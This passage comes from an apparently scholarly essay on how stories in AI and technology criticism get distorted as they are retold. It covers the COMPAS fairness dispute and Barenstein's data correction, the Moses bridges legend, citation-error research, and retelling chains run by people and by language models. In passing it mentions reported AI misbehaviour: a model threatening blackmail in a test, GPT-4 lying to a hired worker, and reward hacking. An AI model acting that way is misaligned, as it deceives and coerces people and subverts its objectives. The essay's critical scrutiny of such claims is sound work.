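In a paper soon after the dispute began, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that an equation connects the two sides' measures. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend. Positive predictive value (PPV), the measure Northpointe compared, is the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

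The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly labels p(1 − FNR)N of them high risk. These are a fraction PPV of everyone with the label, so for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with the label who don't reoffend. Multiplying gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

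FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For Black defendants in ProPublica's file, p is 0.514, PPV is 0.630 and FNR is 0.280. For white defendants they are 0.394, 0.591 and 0.477. Using the unrounded counts,

Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448

White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235.

These are ProPublica's false positive rates (it published the first as 44.9 percent after rounding), calculated here from an equation that contains Northpointe's figures, and neither side had miscounted.

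The equation also shows where the gap comes from. The odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Among defendants who reoffended, the share COMPAS had labeled high-risk was 1.38 times as large for Black defendants. The label was slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which narrowed the gap by multiplying it by 0.85. The product, 1.63 × 1.38 × 0.85, is 1.91, so a Black defendant who didn't reoffend was nearly twice as likely as a white one to be labeled high-risk.

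If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot have the same PPV, FPR and FNR for both. A designer can equalise two of these measures, but the third will then differ. The table combines the reoffending rates in ProPublica's file with invented targets, and lists the figure for Black defendants before that for white defendants.

| What the designer equalises | PPV | False positive rate | False negative rate |
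|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and false negatives | 60% / 60% | 46% / 28% | 35% / 35% |
| False positives and false negatives | 70% / 58% | 30% / 30% | 35% / 35% |
| PPV and false positives | 60% / 60% | 30% / 30% | 58% / 31% |

ProPublica reported in December 2016 that researchers considered the disparity mathematically inevitable. Retellings that end with its first story leave this out.

The mathematics does not determine which measure matters most. ProPublica's measure looks at defendants who did not reoffend. They had done nothing to deserve a higher-risk label, but the Black defendants among them were nearly twice as likely as the white defendants to receive one. There seems little reason for them to be consoled that the label was equally reliable for everyone who received it.

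However, a false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 Black people for trivial offences, and that all of them received low scores and none reoffended. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45 percent to 29 percent, even though COMPAS would not have treated anyone better and the additional arrests would have harmed 1,000 people. Barenstein notes that Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel have questioned comparisons of false positive rates between groups.

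A score based only on a person's neighbourhood could satisfy predictive parity without using any information that distinguishes a careful resident from a reckless one. Neither measure is enough to show that a score treats individuals fairly.

### Barenstein's correction

For three years, researchers used ProPublica's file without noticing that it contained too many reoffenders. Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, found the error in independent research by plotting the dates on which people had taken the COMPAS questionnaire.

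ProPublica's records ended around 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if the county had assessed them by 1 April 2014. It kept people assessed after that date if they had reoffended, but dropped them if they had not, because two years had not passed. For example, someone assessed in October 2014 would be kept if they were arrested again in January 2015, but dropped if they were not arrested again in the 18 months before the records ended. As a result, everyone in the file who was assessed in the last nine months of 2014 was a reoffender, apart from a few people assessed on 1 April itself.

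Barenstein found that the file wrongly included 998 people, 31 percent of its two-year reoffenders. Removing them lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1 percent to 36.2 percent.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Reoffending rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| PPV, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| PPV, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
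| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 47.7% | 48.8% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after its mistake is corrected. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and all 998 extra people had reoffended. The false negative rates could have changed a great deal, but the extra reoffenders had nearly the same mix of scores as the others. In the corrected file, 63 percent of reoffenders had a high-risk label, compared with 62 percent of the 998.

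Northpointe's figures change more. The high-risk label becomes much less reliable for both groups, and about half of the white defendants who received it did not reoffend. The gap in PPV also grows from four percentage points to six, which is hard to attribute to chance in samples of this size. "High risk" covers every score from 5 to 10, and Chiodo reports that white defendants' scores clustered at the low end while Black defendants' scores were spread almost evenly. Black defendants with the label would therefore tend to have higher scores than white defendants with the label, and we would expect a larger share of them to reoffend even if each score meant the same thing for both races.

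Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues had noticed the error when they used the file, although both had good reason to look for one. The file was by then perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on fair algorithms, where it serves as a benchmark for comparing methods. Barenstein could find the mistake only because ProPublica had released the file.

Researchers still use the uncorrected version. Xiong and Gao (*Technical Report*, October 2026) analysed how much of the variation in reoffending is due to age, race and sex. They used all 7,214 people and did not mention the correction. Age accounted for about 13 percent of the variation, race for 5 percent and sex for 3 percent. Their analysis does not use the COMPAS scores, and work like this uses "COMPAS" as the name of a collection of arrest records.

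The dataset also has smaller problems. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases. It left out 756 people for no apparent reason. Barenstein did not explore the matching errors, and he left out the same 756 people so that his results would be comparable.

### Age and accuracy

ProPublica also concluded that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2018 because ProPublica had assumed that the score changes by the same amount with each year of age. When they tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS, the score did not seem to be linear in age, although Northpointe had described it that way.

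For example, suppose a score depends only on age, and is 9 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. The best-fitting straight line through these points predicts 8.5, 5 and 1.5. People aged 20 score half a point above the line, and people aged 30 score one point below it. A group with more 20-year-olds and fewer 30-year-olds than another group would seem to receive unfairly high scores for its members' ages, even though the score depends on nothing else.

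After allowing for a curved relationship between age and the score, Rudin's team found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. This weakens ProPublica's claim about similar defendants but does not affect the error rates, which are calculated directly from the counts without any assumption about age.

Critics also argue that COMPAS predicts poorly. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that it was about 65 percent accurate, roughly the same as people with no expertise in criminal justice. ProPublica's figure of 61 percent, which Chiodo sets beside Northpointe's claim of 68 percent, is the PPV for all defendants together, though it is often mistaken for overall accuracy. It falls to 52 percent in the corrected file.

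The correction makes the accuracy look even less impressive. In the corrected file, COMPAS classifies 66 percent of people correctly, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would be correct for 64 percent. But COMPAS does separate people by risk to some extent, since 52 percent of those labelled high risk reoffended, compared with 24 percent of those labelled low risk. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts every correct prediction equally.

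### Arrests and crimes

All of these figures treat a new arrest as a new crime. Some people commit crimes without being caught, and police arrest some people who have done nothing. If both errors were equally common in every group, the comparison between groups would be less precise but not necessarily biased. But if police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the data will exaggerate how often Black defendants reoffend compared with white defendants.

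In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) collect evidence that this happens. By one estimate they cite, Black people make up 12.5 percent of users of illegal drugs but 29 percent of those arrested for drug offences. They conclude that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending, though not as a measure of rearrest.

This is a serious objection to Northpointe's defence. Suppose that 100 of the 349 white defendants in ProPublica's file who were labelled high risk and not arrested again had committed new crimes, while none of their Black counterparts had. The PPV would rise from 59 to 71 percent for white defendants and stay at 63 percent for Black defendants. The high-risk label, which seemed to mean much the same for both groups, would then exaggerate the danger from Black defendants relative to white ones.

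The figure of 100 is invented, and no one can calculate the real figure from the data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves say there is no reliable data on who commits crimes. The bias is also likely to vary by offence, because police have far more discretion over drug possession than over a shooting with witnesses. ProPublica's main analysis counts arrests for both.

The scores may have changed the outcomes they were supposed to predict. Cowgill found that longer detention before trial affects whether people later reoffend. If a high score kept someone in jail longer, and that person lost a job and then stole something, the prediction would appear correct in the data.

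### Race, sentencing and training data

COMPAS does not appear to use race, though people who hear that it is biased against Black people might assume it does. The factors that Chiodo quotes from Northpointe's guide do not include race. Outsiders can't inspect the whole formula, so this depends partly on the company's word, but even Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, among its harshest critics, accept that the model does not consider race. Leaving race out does not make the score neutral, since employment, past arrests and the arrests of one's friends all differ between groups, partly because of how employers and police have treated those groups.

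Another common mistake is to say that ProPublica studied sentencing. Chiodo gives all four error rates correctly, but under the heading "COMPAS sentencing algorithm". Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that ProPublica showed COMPAS gives Black people "longer probation periods or prison time" more often, but the sentence they quote in support is about defendants who received the wrong risk label. ProPublica compared labels with later arrests among people awaiting trial, so its error rates don't measure sentencing. The confusion is understandable, because ProPublica also reported that courts use such scores at every stage, from setting bond to more fundamental decisions about a defendant's freedom.

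Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also call ProPublica's data the "training dataset" of COMPAS, meaning the examples from which its makers built the formula. That can't be right, because the data include scores that Broward County produced with the finished product. Downey's *Predicting Crime*, an exercise in reproducing ProPublica's analysis, describes a file with a row for each defendant and 53 columns, including those scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's own appendix describes the main variable in their data as "the output of the COMPAS system". Barenstein points out that the data Northpointe used to build COMPAS are secret.

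This mistake affects one of their main conclusions. They trained a standard statistical model on the data, and its predictions favoured non-Black people more than the data did. On their measure, equal treatment scores 1, the original data scored 0.48 and the model scored 0.38. They concluded that models like COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data. But their model was trained to imitate COMPAS's scores, so the experiment shows that an imitation of COMPAS can be more lopsided than the original, not whether COMPAS was more lopsided than the data its makers used.

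An imitation can exaggerate a difference because it has to give the same label to people it can't tell apart. If 60 percent of people in one category and 30 percent in another have high scores, the safest guess is "high" for everyone in the first category and "low" for everyone in the second, which turns a two-to-one difference into a difference between everyone and no one. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right to warn that this can happen when someone trains a new system on the decisions of an old one. They also acknowledge that they did not test COMPAS itself.

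### Does race cause higher scores?

The article's other main claim is that race causes higher scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a difference in averages doesn't prove bias, since the groups may differ in age or other ways, so they use three methods to compare similar people. One gives more weight to people who are underrepresented in their group, such as older Black defendants, until the groups are alike. Another matches each Black defendant with a similar person of another race. The third divides everyone into many small categories of similar people and compares scores within each. The methods give fairly similar results, with Black people scoring 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar people.

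This approach is more careful than comparing averages, but it can only adjust for what is in the data. According to the article, the estimates control for criminal history, but its list of variables includes age, sex, marital status, custody status and the agency that gave the test, and nothing about past arrests or convictions. Criminal history is one of the main things COMPAS measures. If Black defendants in Broward County had longer records on average, all three methods would count the resulting difference in scores as an effect of race.

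If a formula doesn't use race, two people with identical answers get identical scores, so any difference that remains between "otherwise similar" people must come from answers that the researchers did not have. Their data also combine three different COMPAS scores, for reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court, in roughly equal numbers, so the estimate isn't specific to the score that ProPublica tested.

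Race could still be a cause in a broader sense. If police arrest Black people more readily, race affects their criminal records, which in turn affect their scores. Someone who wants to include this indirect effect should not adjust for criminal history, because that would remove it. Xiong and Gao leave earlier offences out of one of their models for this reason. On this view, the 12 to 19 percent may reflect unequal policing as well as real differences in behaviour, and the data can't separate the two. That is a defensible claim about society, but it is weaker than the claim that COMPAS scores two people with the same record differently because of their race.

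Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use the causal claim to argue that making such scores fairer need not endanger the public. If arrests are a biased measure of crime, a model that gets worse at predicting arrests may not get worse at predicting crime. The logic is sound, but we can't determine from it how large a correction to make, and they concede that a correction could go too far.

In their experiments, the results depended heavily on the kind of fairness chosen. One model had to label the same share of each group low risk. The version that came closest gave the same label to 607 of 621 Black people and 614 of 623 others, so it equalized the shares largely by no longer distinguishing between people. Another model had to have equal error rates. Its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 69 percent for Black people and rose from 80 percent to 82 percent for everyone else. This requirement did much less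 damage, and the damage would be smaller still if some of the lost accuracy was only accuracy in predicting whom the police arrest.

### Counts, definitions and gaps

The error rates are reliable. Among Broward County defendants who had no new arrest within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. This still holds after Barenstein's correction, and Northpointe never showed that the underlying counts were wrong. The finding describes how often this happened in one county in 2013 and 2014, and the rates may differ in other places that use COMPAS.

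Whether this makes COMPAS biased depends on what fairness requires. Someone who thinks innocent people should face the same risk of a damaging label whatever their race has good grounds to call it biased, while someone who thinks a label should mean the same thing for everyone has good grounds to call it roughly fair, at least as a predictor of arrest. A writer who reports only one of these judgements as the finding chooses a definition of fairness for the reader.

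The data can't show how many people of either race committed new crimes, how Northpointe's formula works, or whether judges would have made fairer decisions without the score. To answer the last question, we would need to compare judges' decisions with and without the score, but ProPublica's data doesn't record what judges would have decided without it.

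## How stories change as they are repeated

In 1994 a former student assistant of Joerges published his first article, in Germany's leading sociology journal, and ended it with the bridge story, citing Winner's essay. In his version, Moses was a famous New York architect who designed the bridges in the 1930s, over Autobahnen that were the only way to reach the beaches of Long Island. He wrote that Winner noticed how low the bridges were, grew suspicious and found out why, and that they were still keeping people out decades after Moses's death.

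Joerges listed seven details that the article had changed or invented: Moses as an architect, the 1930s, the Autobahnen, the lack of any other road, the height of the bridges as a technical norm, Moses as long dead, and Winner as a detective. He reported that none of them is in Winner's essay, but all appear in other people's retellings.

Most of these errors are harmless. Work on the parkways began in the 1920s and Moses died in 1981, but neither date affects the argument, and "Autobahn" may have been the nearest German word. Joerges was also a little harsh about the technical norm, since Winner did write that Moses built the overpasses "according to specifications". Two of the changes do matter. The first is the claim that no other road led to the beaches, which would mean that the bridges shut out everyone who came by bus. In fact, buses took other routes. The second is the claim that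 Winner grew suspicious and measured a bridge. In Caro's book, the planner Lee Koppelman did this. The change makes Winner look like a second source for the story, when he had read it in Caro's biography.

### Five recurring changes

Writers have altered the other founding examples in similar ways.

| Change | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt disappears | Hubert Dreyfus reprinted the tank story without the words "the legend of" | a rumour looks like an event |
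| The arrangement of a test disappears | The *New Yorker* credited GPT-4 with the evaluators' idea of hiring a worker | behaviour looks spontaneous |
| A motive or cause appears | Facebook's engineers became alarmed and shut down their bots | a routine adjustment looks like a narrow escape |
| The scope widens | One model's 96 percent of test runs became "96% of AI Models" | a result from one test looks like a general rate |
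| A retelling replaces the source | MIRI's survey cited DeepMind for the boat instead of OpenAI | readers who check the reference find a later version |

Retellings are usually shorter than their sources, which largely explains why they leave out doubts and context, but not why writers add motives. Joerges thought the bridge story spread easily because it seems to describe a concrete historical event but leaves room for many interpretations, so each writer can fit it to a theory. The French sociologist Bruno Latour, for example, cited Winner in an article on automatic door closers, which he said discriminate against people carrying packages.

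The fifth change is that writers credit the story to a later retelling, which makes the other changes harder to find. Joerges mentions a 1997 review by Ilana Löwy that credits the Moses example to two books from 1995, fifteen years after Winner's essay. A reader who looks up either book will find the story there and may think the reference is sound.

### How often citations misstate their sources

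Medicine has the best figures on how often citations misreport their sources, because researchers there have been checking cited sources against the claims they are meant to support since the 1980s. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 citations. They estimated that 16.9 percent of citations were wrong in some way and that 8.0 percent were seriously wrong, usually because the source did not support the claim at all. A typical minor error is writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

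Baethge and Jergas had published a much higher estimate, 25.4 percent, ten years earlier. That estimate was too high because many of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, and authors often cite one reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to the 28 studies in the old review, they got 17.0 percent. They found no improvement over nearly four decades, so the drop between their two estimates doesn't show that doctors have become more careful.

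Error rates vary widely between studies. By their calculation, another similar study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. Such errors also occur outside medicine. *Telephone Games*, a history of how psychologists came to use a questionable statistical measure, cites a check of 3,347 claims in psychology articles, which found that 9.5 percent completely mischaracterised the research they cited.

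An error rate of 8 percent per citation accumulates when writers cite each other. Suppose each retelling relies only on the one before it and has an 8 percent chance of seriously misstating it. The chance that nine retellings in a row avoid a serious error is then 0.92⁹, or about 47 percent. Real chains may be more accurate, because some writers go back to the source, or less accurate, because writers may be tempted to retell famous stories from memory.

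Some researchers cite a source without looking at it. In *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, about 20 percent of respondents admitted that at least once in the previous three years they had copied other people's citations to give the impression of having consulted a source. A researcher who takes a reference to OpenAI's post from someone else's bibliography and describes the boat from memory is doing the same thing.

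Numbers can spread with as little evidence as anecdotes can. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced a common estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that gave no evidence for it. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles and 37 times in the popular media. Other works had cited those articles 4,125 times in total. Some writers had changed the number or what it referred to.

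### A hypothesis that became a fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed a single belief through an entire literature, whereas studies of error rates treat each citation separately. Many specialists believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed this claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

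Four influential papers reported laboratory evidence for the claim, but all came from the same laboratory, and two probably described mostly the same data. Six other papers reported evidence that weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. The four favourable papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to the ten papers. The laboratory behind them also wrote two of the six neglected papers, so dislike of a rival laboratory can't fully explain the difference.

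Greenberg also counted citation paths, which a reader can follow from paper to paper. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four laboratory papers, there are 40 paths from the ten papers to the laboratory evidence. An eleventh paper that cites the review adds four more, although nobody has done another experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, citations supporting the claim grew sevenfold, to 636, while supporting paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Only 28 paths led to criticism. One review article, which contained no new data, lay on 63 percent of all the paths.

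Within this network, Greenberg found several of the changes that affect AI stories. One laboratory paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation, the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact by citation alone. Another paper had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation, which he calls citation diversion. Nine of the 37 citations for the idea that the protein appears early were to papers that did not discuss the question.

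Greenberg tested whether selective citation had made the claim look established. He simulated a citation network in which every paper that supported the claim also cited the contrary findings available at the time, then ranked the papers by their pattern of links, much as a search engine ranks web pages. In this network, five of the six neglected papers joined the most authoritative group.

Greenberg didn't test whether the claim about the protein was true. He also studied a single case that he chose himself, so his study can't show how common the pattern is. Its main lesson for founding examples is how much citations can depend on review articles. Most paths in Greenberg's network went through a few reviews, just as most people who cite the bridges rely on Winner's essay, which contains no new evidence about them.

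### Stories passed along a chain of people

Citation studies can't easily show what a writer read, forgot or left out on purpose. In a transmission chain experiment, researchers control what each person reads. They give a story to one person, who retells it to a second, who retells that version to a third, as in the game of telephone. Researchers compare each version with the original, and they run several chains with the same story so that one careless person's omission doesn't decide the result.

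People are more likely to pass on some details than others. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, describe five transmission chain experiments. In one, a young woman flies to Australia, sits next to a man with a nasty cold and gets moved to business class. The unpleasant events survive better than the pleasant ones. The story also includes a man who takes an old woman's bag and could be either helping or robbing her, and he tends to become a thief in retellings. In another experiment, a student's affair with a professor survives better than the weather or a missed lecture. Warnings that a product could injure someone outlast both neutral facts and ordinary complaints.

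Most of the change happens in the first retelling, after which the story becomes fairly stable. The story of the bridges fits this pattern. Winner shortened a few pages of Caro to three paragraphs, merging the permits with the bridges, and left later writers much less to cut.

The experiments also suggest that the blackmail test became so famous because it contains a threat and an affair, the two kinds of detail that survive retelling best. The number of runs and the researchers' removal of every ethical alternative are neither social nor frightening. The story about Facebook's change to its training resembles the one about the man with the bag, since a short account leaves the reason open and retellers chose the alarming one. However, none of these experiments used a story about AI, and journalists can reread their source, which people in a chain usually can't. The comparison is therefore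 more useful for identifying which details are likely to be lost in retelling than for explaining any particular article.

### Chains of language models

Language models now write many retellings, including the news story with the "96% of AI Models" headline. Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT-3 the material from the five experiments and asked it to shorten each text, then its own summary, for three steps. It favoured the same kinds of detail as people did, including the unpleasant events and the affair, and it usually turned the man with the bag into a thief.

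A model has no childhood experiences that could explain these preferences, so Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that it picked them up from human writing. They ran only five chains per experiment, used one model from January 2023, and told it that it could omit information. Still, the results matched human results in all five experiments, which is good evidence that the model's summaries were not neutral.

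In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and much longer chains. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it. Each copy of the model received the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts with the next. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 of the 26 details (34 percent) survived. The losses were steepest in the first 20 steps. Asking the model to present the final version to a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

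The details that survived were mainly the names of people and places and the cost of the project. Survey percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly. A reader at the end of the chain would probably learn who was spending how much, but not that a councilman thought the budget was likely to rise. Retellings of the CAPTCHA story similarly kept the model, the worker and the lie but dropped the evaluators' instructions.

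In a separate experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with texts that expressed different degrees of certainty. The model moved them all towards moderate confidence, making hesitant texts more confident and emphatic ones less so. This could be as misleading as making everything sound more certain, because a rumour about a tank detector and a carefully controlled study of X-rays would end up sounding about equally reliable. Emotional language also became milder. That doesn't contradict the 2023 result, since a summary can still report a theft while leaving out how upset the victim was.

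Human readers remembered fewer facts from the versions that had passed through the chain than from the originals, but rated those versions as more credible and polished. People who treat polish as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the version that contains less evidence.

Few news stories pass through 100 models, and all 100 steps used the same model with the same instruction. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models translated texts back and forth between languages. Using more languages or more models often increased the distortion, while a stricter prompt and less randomness in word choice reduced it.

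The wording of the instructions given to models also affects what an experiment seems to prove about them. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that rumours stayed fairly accurate as they passed through a chain of 15 AI agents. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of such simulations, points out that the agents had been told to be accurate. It repeats the experiment without that instruction and reports that the rumours drifted from the original significantly faster. The critique says the earlier accuracy "vanished", which overstates its finding of a faster decline. But the experiment does show that part of the accuracy came from the instruction, which a short summary of the original study could easily omit.

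### What happens after a correction

Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined whether published corrections put an end to a mistaken story. They studied the Hawthorne effect, the supposed tendency of people to behave differently because researchers are observing them, which is named after studies at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s. They chose three well-known articles that criticised the idea and read 613 later articles that cited them.

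| Criticism | Later articles affirming the effect | Neutral | Rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 197 | 63 | 17 |
| Jones, 1992 | 103 | 19 | 18 |
| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 168 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 468 | 105 | 40 |

In 404 of the 468, the author cited the critical article as though it supported the effect. Jones had concluded that there was "slender or no evidence" of a Hawthorne effect in the data he examined, yet 60 articles cited him as evidence for it. Most who cited him had probably not read him, or not understood him. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* similarly miscited Woolgar and Cooper in support of the bridge story.

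The totals may understate how persuasive the critics were. A researcher whom Jones convinced has no reason to mention the Hawthorne effect again and so isn't counted, while one who still believes in it needs something to cite. Letrud and Hernes acknowledge that the silent group could be the majority. But later readers see only the published work, in which believers outnumber sceptics by nearly twelve to one.

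In 1998 a citation index listed 151 journal articles citing Winner's essay or the book that reprinted it. The count was certainly too low, because the index did not cover books, and Winner told Joerges that almost every book about technology on his shelves quoted the essay. Woolgar and Cooper expected the story to keep spreading, as urban legends do. Joerges, who had corrected the story, replied in 1999 that he expected "fewer, not more citations". He thought the story was useful only in the academic debate about whether planners can control society through what they build, and that interest in this debate was fading.

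His reasoning has held up badly. The politicians and journalists who argued over the bridges in 2021 had no interest in sociological theories of control. They used the story in a new way, to argue about racism and infrastructure, and computer scientists had found another use for it in papers about machine learning.

That doesn't settle whether scholars cite Winner's essay less often. A larger total would not by itself refute Joerges, because academics publish far more than they did in 1999. One would need the share of articles on technology that cite Winner each year, and would also have to read them, as Letrud and Hernes did. Joerges predicted that fewer writers would tell the story as true, but a plain count would include articles that cite Winner to dispute the story or to discuss his tomato harvester example.

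### Debunkings are retellings too

Corrections are repeated in the same way as the stories they correct, and they lose the same kinds of detail. In the best-known case, many people have heard that spinach is rich in iron, and many have also heard that this was a mistake, because a nineteenth-century chemist misplaced a decimal point and made the figure ten times too high. In "Academic Urban Legends" (2014), Ole Bjørn Rekdal showed that the decimal-point story has no more evidence behind it than the claim that spinach is rich in iron.

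In a 1977 magazine article, reproduced in *The wrong old narrative*, the nutrition professor Arnold Bender wrote cautiously that the fame of spinach "appears to have been based on a misplaced decimal point". A 1981 article by Hamblin in the *British Medical Journal* presented the error as fact, saying that German chemists had discovered it in the 1930s, but gave no reference. *Academic urban legends about spinach and iron*, a forum post by skybrian, quotes Rekdal's view that this was most likely the decisive moment. In 1982 Bender himself stated the error as fact. Rekdal could not tell whether Bender had looked into it or had been influenced by Hamblin. If Hamblin influenced him, Bender had accepted his own guess as fact after a medical journal printed it as one.

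Later writers dated the error to 1870 or the 1890s and disagreed about who had found it. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, their references do not lead back to any study that reports a decimal error. The criminologist Mike Sutton proposed that the high figures came from contaminated samples or from confusing dried spinach with fresh.

The debunkers were right that spinach is not an especially good source of iron, but they blamed the belief that it was on a misplaced decimal point, which was unproven. This explanation probably helped them convince more people, because a misplaced decimal point is much easier to remember than a contaminated sample. Readers who enjoyed seeing other people's gullibility exposed had little reason to suspect that they were accepting the explanation too easily.

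Knowing about the problem doesn't protect writers from it. Rekdal also traced quotations of a warning by Katherine Frost Bruner, a former editorial assistant at the American Psychological Association, that an inaccurate reference is a worse sin than an incomplete one. The great majority of them misquoted her.

Writers have also simplified Joerges's debunking, citing it to call the bridge story a myth and dropping his hedges. Joerges had once helped to spread the story, and his list of works that tell it approvingly includes his own 1988 article. To explain the story's appeal, he adapted a famous line that he said Victor Hugo was "alleged" to have written, that an idea whose time has come is greater than mighty armies. The journal's editor added a footnote about the line's origin. Hugo had written that one can resist an invasion of armies but not of ideas. In 1943 an American magazine printed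 a more vivid version in a subscription advertisement, describing it as the last entry in Hugo's diary. Librarians could not find the diary, and the man responsible for the advertisement could not remember where he found the quotation.

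## What a field should do when a founding example is weak

Many people who tell the tank story know that it may be false and tell it anyway. The programmer Neil Fraser (1998) told it and then admitted that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrated a real problem with neural networks. Other writers tell a doubtful story with a warning, replace it with a documented case, or drop it.

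### Keep, label, replace or drop

People have drawn very different lessons from the tank story, but Fraser's defence assumes that it has only one, which holds whether or not the event happened. Fraser's lesson was that nobody can analyse a network with more than a few dozen neurons. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* includes a version in which Hubert Dreyfus concludes that a network must resemble the human brain to generalise as people do, and another that Dennis Polis used in a 2012 argument about whether the soul is immaterial. Because there is no record of the event, nobody can use its details to show that any of these lessons is wrong. A real case can provide that kind of evidence. For example, Thomas Dietterich's discovery of the bubbles shows that people can sometimes find out what a network has learned.

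Warning the audience is more honest. Eliezer Yudkowsky did so in 2008, when he called the tank story a parable that might or might not be fact. But people who retell the story tend to leave out the warning. Joerges thought social scientists couldn't do without parables and so should handle them carefully in teaching. A warning works best when the doubt is part of the lesson. For example, a teacher could use the bridges to show how hard it is to infer an official's motive from what the official built.

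Gwern Branwen, who collected versions of the tank story, wants people to use documented cases instead. He argues that a legend can't tell anyone how common or serious a problem is, and that researchers who build diagnostic tools need real failures to test them on. He also thinks the tank story makes AI failures seem amusing and easy to spot. These are good reasons to replace the story. He is less convincing when he says that biased training data tends to be self-limiting because a system's errors supply new examples to learn from. That works only if someone notices the errors, and a hospital that never rechecks a network's diagnoses won't notice them.

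A replacement needs the same checks as the story it replaces. Branwen lists real cases, though he marks some only as possible. One is a skin-cancer classifier that reportedly treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, because dermatologists measure the lesions that worry them. He points out that this problem was reported in the press but not in the researchers' paper, and that it is unclear how they detected it. He also lists the Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War, which sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones because they recognised either the smell of the fuel or the fuel canisters. Having two rival explanations is a reason to look for the source before repeating the story. The X-ray study by Zech and colleagues is a safer choice, because they tested the cause.

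The simplest response is to drop the story, which is enough when few people have heard it. If the story is famous, students will probably hear it elsewhere from someone who doesn't know what is wrong with it.

### What an argument loses without its story

A field can choose between these responses by checking whether each step of the argument has support without the story. If every step does, the story was only an illustration, and a documented case can replace it. Any step that relied on the story alone was never more certain than the story.

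Without the bridge example, Langdon Winner could still show that a structure can exclude people, because he also described buildings that shut out disabled people. But his claim that powerful people do this deliberately would rest on Cyrus McCormick's moulding machines. They are good evidence that an owner used technology against a union, but not that anyone built a prejudice into something meant to last for generations.

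The table applies the test to five stories.

| Story removed | Existence claim | Frequency claim | Cause claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Structures can exclude people: survives | Designers often build in prejudice: unsupported even with the story | Officials do this on purpose: weakened |
| Tank detector | Networks can learn shortcuts: survives | They often do: unsupported even with the story | Misleading training pictures cause it: survives |
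| Boat | Reward hacking happens: survives | It is common on some tests: survives | Imperfect measures cause it: survives |
| Tay | Users can get a bot to post abuse: survives | They often succeed: unsupported even with the story | Users taught Tay racism: unproven even with the story |
| COMPAS | An equally reliable label can have unequal error rates: survives | Broward County's error rates: lost | Race causes higher scores: unproven even with the data |

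The stories with the least evidence are the easiest to give up. The field could drop the tank story without losing any evidence about neural networks, but dropping ProPublica's data would remove the only counts in the table that come from a founding example itself. The boat story's claim about how often reward hacking happens still has support because other people later counted cases in language models.

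The test can mislead if we remove only one story at a time. If a claim rests only on two weak anecdotes, removing either one still leaves the other, so both seem dispensable and the claim seems safe. To find out whether a claim is sound, we should remove all the doubtful stories together.

### The cost of a wrong cause

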